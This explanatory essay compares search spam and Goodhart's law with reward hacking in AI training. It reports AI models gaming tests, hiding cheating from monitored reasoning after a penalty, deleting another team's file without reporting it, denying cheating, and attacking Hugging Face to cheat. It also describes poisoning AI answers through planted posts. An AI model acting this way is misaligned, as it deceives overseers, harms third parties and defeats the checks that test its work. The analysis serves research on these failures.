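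Google does not name the sites it demotes, so the evidence about its August 2026 spam update comes from the SEO trade. *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) relayed reports that the update had caught mass-generated AI articles. *The August 2026 Google Spam Update*, by the consultant Glenn Gabe (2026), described four anonymous sites with large losses. The problems he found included AI-generated text, pages filled in from templates, and affiliate sites with little content of their own. The update did not target links, which Google handles separately.

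These reports make it likely that mass-produced AI text was one of Google's targets, but they cannot show how accurately Google identified it. Gabe chose his cases from sites he had seen fall in the rankings and from companies that contacted him after a loss. AI text is now so common that many of the demoted sites would contain some even if Google had ignored it. A better test would compare the demoted sites with similar sites that kept their rank.

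Gabe also says that sites can recover, usually after months without spam. If so, a publisher who can set up new sites cheaply has less reason to wait for a recovery than one with a valuable name.

### Steering answers written by AI

Many searchers now read answers, such as Google's AI Overviews, that a language model has written from several web pages. Publishers call the effort to appear in these answers generative engine optimization, and *SafeGEO* (2026) treats it as an extension of both SEO and web spam. A high rank still seems to help a page appear. In a simulation by Gao and colleagues, the ranking model also wrote answers with citations, and a document it cited outranked one it did not cite about 85 percent of the time.

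*Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) describes two ways to influence a language model's answers. A company can give its own site features that models favor, such as statistics and authoritative formatting. It can also plant posts on platforms that models often cite. In the paper's example, someone asks what to do in Los Angeles, and optimized posts from several sources lead the model to make the French dip sandwich a top recommendation.

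The second method resembles posting links on message boards to raise PageRank, except that the posts no longer need to contain a link. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites research finding that about 30 percent of the citations in AI answers to political queries go to user-generated content. That figure measures how exposed these answers are to manipulation, not how much of the content was manipulated.

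A simpler tactic is for a company to publish a list of the best products in its field and rank its own first. The SEO consultant Lily Ray tested 100 searches for business software and found that when Google's AI answers cited such a list, they omitted its publisher from their recommendations 83 percent of the time (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*). She also found that citations of these lists had fallen by 38 percent.

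Both figures come from Ray, not Google, and Rijo notes that Ray has a commercial interest because consultancies like hers sell help to sites Google has demoted. The 83 percent figure also lacks a baseline. If a little-known company would almost never appear in an answer without its list, a mention in the other 17 percent could easily justify writing one.

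## What search spam shows about AI systems that game their objectives

In 2010 an essay on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, used Google's trouble with spam to argue that badly chosen AI objectives are a real danger. It called the general pattern "optimization by proxy".

At first, people linked to pages because the pages were good, so a search engine could infer a page's quality from the links to it. Once publishers also made links for money, links became weaker evidence of quality.

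An invented example shows how much the evidence can weaken. Suppose 10 percent of pages are good, and 60 percent of good pages have many links, compared with 5 percent of the others. A page with many links then has a 57 percent chance of being good. If link farms raise the share among the other pages to 30 percent, the chance falls to 18 percent, although good pages have as many links as before. If spammers also add so many pages that only 5 percent are good, it falls to about 10 percent. The essay stressed this last effect, in which publishers change the mix of pages that the search engine evaluates.

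AI theorists had described the danger mostly through thought experiments, such as a paperclip-making machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The essay offered the web as a real, smaller-scale example. Google's algorithms were much less intelligent than a person, and experts corrected them constantly, yet reliance on a faulty proxy had still changed what people published.

In the paperclip story the machine does the optimizing, whereas in web search publishers try to raise the scores that PageRank calculates. An AI system that games its objective therefore corresponds to the spammer, and PageRank to the objective. The essay was also too pessimistic in claiming that Google's algorithm could not tell content farms' articles from good ones. Google's Panda update demoted many of these sites in February 2011.

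An SEO practitioner commented that the essay matched their view of the business but somewhat exaggerated spammers' powers. They wrote that it is difficult to make a car insurance website interesting, even with a content farm. They had also never thought of Google as the side with less computing power. The essay described Google that way because a spammer can spend hours on one page, while Google has to judge billions.

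A Google employee who did not work on search said the company wanted to keep its logs of users' activity because searchers, not publishers, control that evidence, so Google can use it to spot manipulation after the fact. When asked what would stop spammers from faking the activity, the employee said it would be surprising if nobody had tried, but suspected that those who did soon went back to easier tricks.

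### Campbell's law and the cobra effect

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial Goodhart into two subtypes, according to whether the regulator tries to steer the other party with an incentive.

Gaming a metric without an incentive is called adversarial misalignment and is linked to Campbell's law, which holds that people will corrupt any measure that others use for important decisions. In one model, the regulator's metric is M = G + X, where G is the regulator's goal and X is everything else that affects the metric. The agent, who has a different goal, favors cases with a high X and a high value to himself.

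A spammer uses link farms to manufacture PageRank for the pages where each visit earns him the most profit. The farms earn him nothing until Google selects pages with high PageRank, and that selection then favors his most profitable pages.

In the cobra effect, the regulator does offer an incentive. The incentive changes the agent's goal from its original G₀ to G₀ + M, and the agent finds a way to raise M that the regulator had not considered. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

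Link farming is mostly a case of Campbell's law. Spammers wanted traffic before PageRank existed, and Google never offered to pay for links. But a blogger who took no interest in PageRank until someone offered money for a link is closer to the cobra breeder.

Reinforcement learning is more like the cobra effect. A model makes many attempts at a task, and the training strengthens whatever led to a high score, or reward. The developer deliberately adds M to the model's goals, hoping this will lead to G.

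*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a LessWrong post, objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful, and that it is defined by who is involved while the other variants are defined statistically. The post later accepts the category but suggests subdividing it, and one proposed division separates cases where the agent falsifies the information that the regulator receives from cases where the incentive itself rewards the wrong thing. In search, a link farm is an example of the first because it supplies false evidence that other people value a page, while a content farm is an example of the second because its articles are what they appear to be, but the ranking rewards them too much. Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had already called the adversarial variant less clear than the rest. He added that failures involving several agents are the same as those involving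 one, except that conflicting goals or poor coordination cause them.

### Optimizing against a reward model

The main parts of the two systems correspond as follows.

| Search | AI training |
|---|---|
| A hand-designed ranking signal, such as PageRank | A reward computed by a fixed rule, such as passing a set of software tests |
| Panda, which learned from raters' answers | A reward model, which learns from people's judgments of AI output |
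| A publisher | The model in training |
| A search engineer | An AI developer |

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured in 2022 what happens when a developer optimizes hard against a reward model. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they treated one large reward model's scores as true quality and used them to train smaller reward models, the proxies. Then they optimized a language model's answers against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating many answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest.

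As optimization continued, the proxy's score kept rising, but true quality typically rose, peaked and then fell. When the researchers kept the highest-scoring answer, the gain in true quality followed this formula:

gain = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The constant α describes how much the proxy helps at first, and β describes how quickly that benefit fades as d grows. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. Larger proxies trained on more data did better. The experiment shows the pattern clearly, but a model also scored the "true quality", so the exact curve may differ for human judgments.

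A less harmful case came to light in 2026. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that OpenAI had made a reward model to give its AI a "nerdy" personality, and that this reward model scored answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models learned to mention goblins, and OpenAI used their output to train further models, which did the same. Panda, which also learned from human judgments, was open to the same kind of error.

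Much of the recent evidence concerns software tests, which resemble PageRank more than Panda. Rogero describes specification gaming, also called "reward hacking", by models that write the expected answers into their code or interfere with the tests. In June 2026 the software company Cursor had an AI auditor examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a programming benchmark. The auditor judged that in 63 percent of the successful solutions, the model had retrieved a known answer instead of working one out.

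It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more often. Rogero reports that Cursor found they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. The benchmark ImpossibleBench also found that they do, except for Claude models, but another benchmark, SpecBench, found that more capable models cheated less.

### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to this reasoning.

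According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, but signs of cheating in its solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If the number of cheats also rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned cheats roughly quadrupled, while the number of mentioned ones fell by about a tenth.

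In a comparable run, after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model discussed cheating about as often throughout. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop discussing cheating. It may not have caused the extra cheating, since training can reinforce successful cheats without a penalty. The run was also small and did not contribute to any model that Google released.

Spammers probably did something similar when they made their link farms irregular, giving up a little PageRank to remove the sign that engineers were looking for. In both cases, penalizing a visible sign of cheating made the sign less common but didn't stop the cheating.

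A spammer who varies his links knows what he is hiding, but the model can learn to hide a shortcut without intending to. Suppose two attempts use the same shortcut and only one mentions it. If the penalty lowers that attempt's score, training will favor the attempt that doesn't mention the shortcut.

AI developers can avoid this problem more easily than search engines can. Google gave the run as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer can use the reasoning to find a shortcut and fix the task that allowed it. A search engine gains little from detecting a link farm unless it acts against the farm, but acting gives publishers a reason to avoid detection. A developer may still bring the problem back by repeatedly choosing the training method whose models write the most innocent-looking reasoning.

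Forbidding cheating can also change its form. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks with different instructions. Under the strictest instructions, which threatened automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. The models that still cheated searched less for published solutions and more often probed the systems that ran the test. Four of the models cheated more often when told not to. The overall drop is still a large improvement, and many of Google's spam updates might look good by that standard.

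### How much cheating rates vary

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of its scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

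Averaged over 25 scenarios, cheating rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 percent of runs. Such large differences, even between one company's models, suggest that training on proxies doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. The reason for the differences is unclear from these rates alone. The models that cheated less may have had better training tasks, been trained directly against cheating, or been better at recognizing a test.

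The choice of test matters too. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

### Where the comparison is weakest

Publishers wanted money before PageRank existed, but a model has no interest in its reward before training, so "adversary" is an odd word for a model, at least at first. In an early example that Rogero describes, a simulated boat went around in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing its race. It did this because training had strengthened a behavior that scored well, not because it had a plan to defeat its designers.

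Training might still give a model goals closer to a spammer's. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organization, trained the model o3 on information about what users, developers and the grading program each preferred. When these preferences conflicted, o3 favored the grader, and did so more strongly as its original training progressed. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training a model to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm raised its rate of successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm from 28 to 78 percent. All of those tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably made the habit easier to transfer.

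The effect also depends on the model. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers found it harder than expected to produce cheating with reinforcement learning. They suspected that Qwen 3 models do not readily carry a tendency to cheat from one coding problem to another.

Because training shapes a model's goals, developers also have a method that is unavailable to Google, which cannot retrain publishers. With "inoculation prompting", a developer tells the model during training that exploiting the scoring is allowed. The model may still learn the exploit, but it does not also learn to disobey instructions. Rogero calls this one of the more successful remedies, though it has gaps and researchers do not fully understand why it works.

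Google also keeps its ranking signals secret, while a model in training receives a score for every attempt. Models therefore have far more chances to find a flaw than publishers do, so they may find one faster than search spam would lead us to expect.

But publishers can buy data from rank trackers, companies that send Google large numbers of searches and record the results. In October 2026 one tracker, Nozzle, reported in *Google Plays Dumb* that Google was apparently giving trackers misleading results. Nozzle said that a search for "easy strawberry jam" returned pages about a television series called *Easy*, and that from mid-September the problem affected up to two fifths of the result pages it collected in a day. Nozzle has a stake in the matter because it sells ranking data, and it can only infer Google's motive. An AI developer could not easily copy the tactic, because misleading rewards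 would train the model badly. But the developer can keep some tests out of training and use them to check whether a rising reward reflects better work.

Google can usually correct its mistakes. If spam ranks first for "dresses", some readers waste a little time, and Google can later demote the page. AI developers can retrain a model or fix a faulty task, but they may also notice problems late. Google took months to catch J.C. Penney's paid links. OpenAI's models exploited one of the company's internal systems for over two months, by Rogero's account, before a crash in July 2026 revealed the problem. OpenAI fixed the flaws and continued training. Days later the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and they soon began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

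OpenAI could repair its own system but could not undo an attack on another company. Search spam is good evidence that people who correct a proxy may have to keep correcting it, but it is almost no evidence about mistakes that nobody can reverse.

Correcting a cheat may also discourage imitation less among AI agents than among publishers. A publisher who sees Google demote a competitor for buying links has some reason not to buy them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", and nearly all did when it was labeled "accepted".

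The comparison can also make optimization sound more harmful than it is. An SEO practitioner who commented on the LessWrong essay often wondered what interesting material clients could publish about their field, but the bigger problem was persuading them to publish it. In the Technion's ranking competitions, the students' winning documents improved slightly. The essay suggested that if Google's methods kept improving, spammers would eventually have to produce pages as good as real content.

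This is consistent with the 2022 experiment, in which quality also rose before it fell. The proxy's score rises both before and after quality peaks, so a developer who looks only at that score cannot tell when to stop. The developer also needs a measure of quality that was not used in training.

The comparison assumes that Google wanted to show people the best pages, but Google also sells advertising, including ads on other companies' sites. The LessWrong essay's author thought that some pages deliberately left searchers unsatisfied so that they would click on an ad. A commenter suggested that Google could probably detect such pages by combining its search and advertising data, but might have no incentive to do so. If so, some spam survived because Google put up with it, and Goodhart's law would not fully explain it.

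This objection is stronger for content farms than for link farms. Researchers found spam among the pages with the highest PageRank, and that finding does not depend on what Google wanted. Panda is also evidence that Google did not simply tolerate content farms. But AI companies have mixed motives too. A company that trains a chatbot on users' ratings wants helpful answers, but it also wants people to keep using the product. If the chatbot learns to flatter users, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the company's proxy has failed or is doing what the company wants.
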